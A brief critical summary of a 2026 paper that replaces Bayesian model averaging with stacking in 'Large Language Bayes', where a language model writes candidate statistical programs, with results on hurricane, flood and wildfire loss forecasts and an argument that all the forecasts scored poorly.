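Large Language Bayes, which Justin Domke proposed in 2025, uses a language model to write many candidate statistical models from a description of a problem, then combines their results by Bayesian model averaging. Nobody expects any of the candidates to be true, so averaging is likely to concentrate on a single false one. Bhide, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Stacking-Based Weighting for Large Language Bayes in M-Open Settings*, replaced averaging with a form of stacking that penalizes weights far from the averaging weights. They approximated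 the leave-one-out forecasts, which are too hard to compute exactly.

The test used expected yearly losses from three natural hazards in American counties. For each hazard, the language model wrote 250 programs. Those that ran were trained on 20 counties and then forecast losses in 10 others.

| Hazard | Largest weight, averaging | Largest weights, stacking | Score, averaging | Score, stacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
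| Hurricane | 100% | 76%, 24% | −5.983 | −5.999 |
| Inland flood | 100% | 59%, 41% | −370.340 | −370.340 |
| Wildfire | 99.8% | 67%, 33% | −177.922 | −177.897 |

Stacking spread the weight over more models but forecast no better. For floods, moving 41% of the weight to another program left the score the same to three decimal places, which suggests the two programs made nearly identical forecasts.

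Bhide and colleagues conclude that stacking represents the uncertainty about the models better without losing accuracy. But two of the three scores are very poor under either method. Even if −370 is the total for all ten counties, it averages −37 per county, and the wildfire score averages −18. A forecast that spread its probability evenly over every loss from zero to a trillion dollars would have scored −14 per county. Mixing these programs could not help much because the forecasts that received the weight were all bad.
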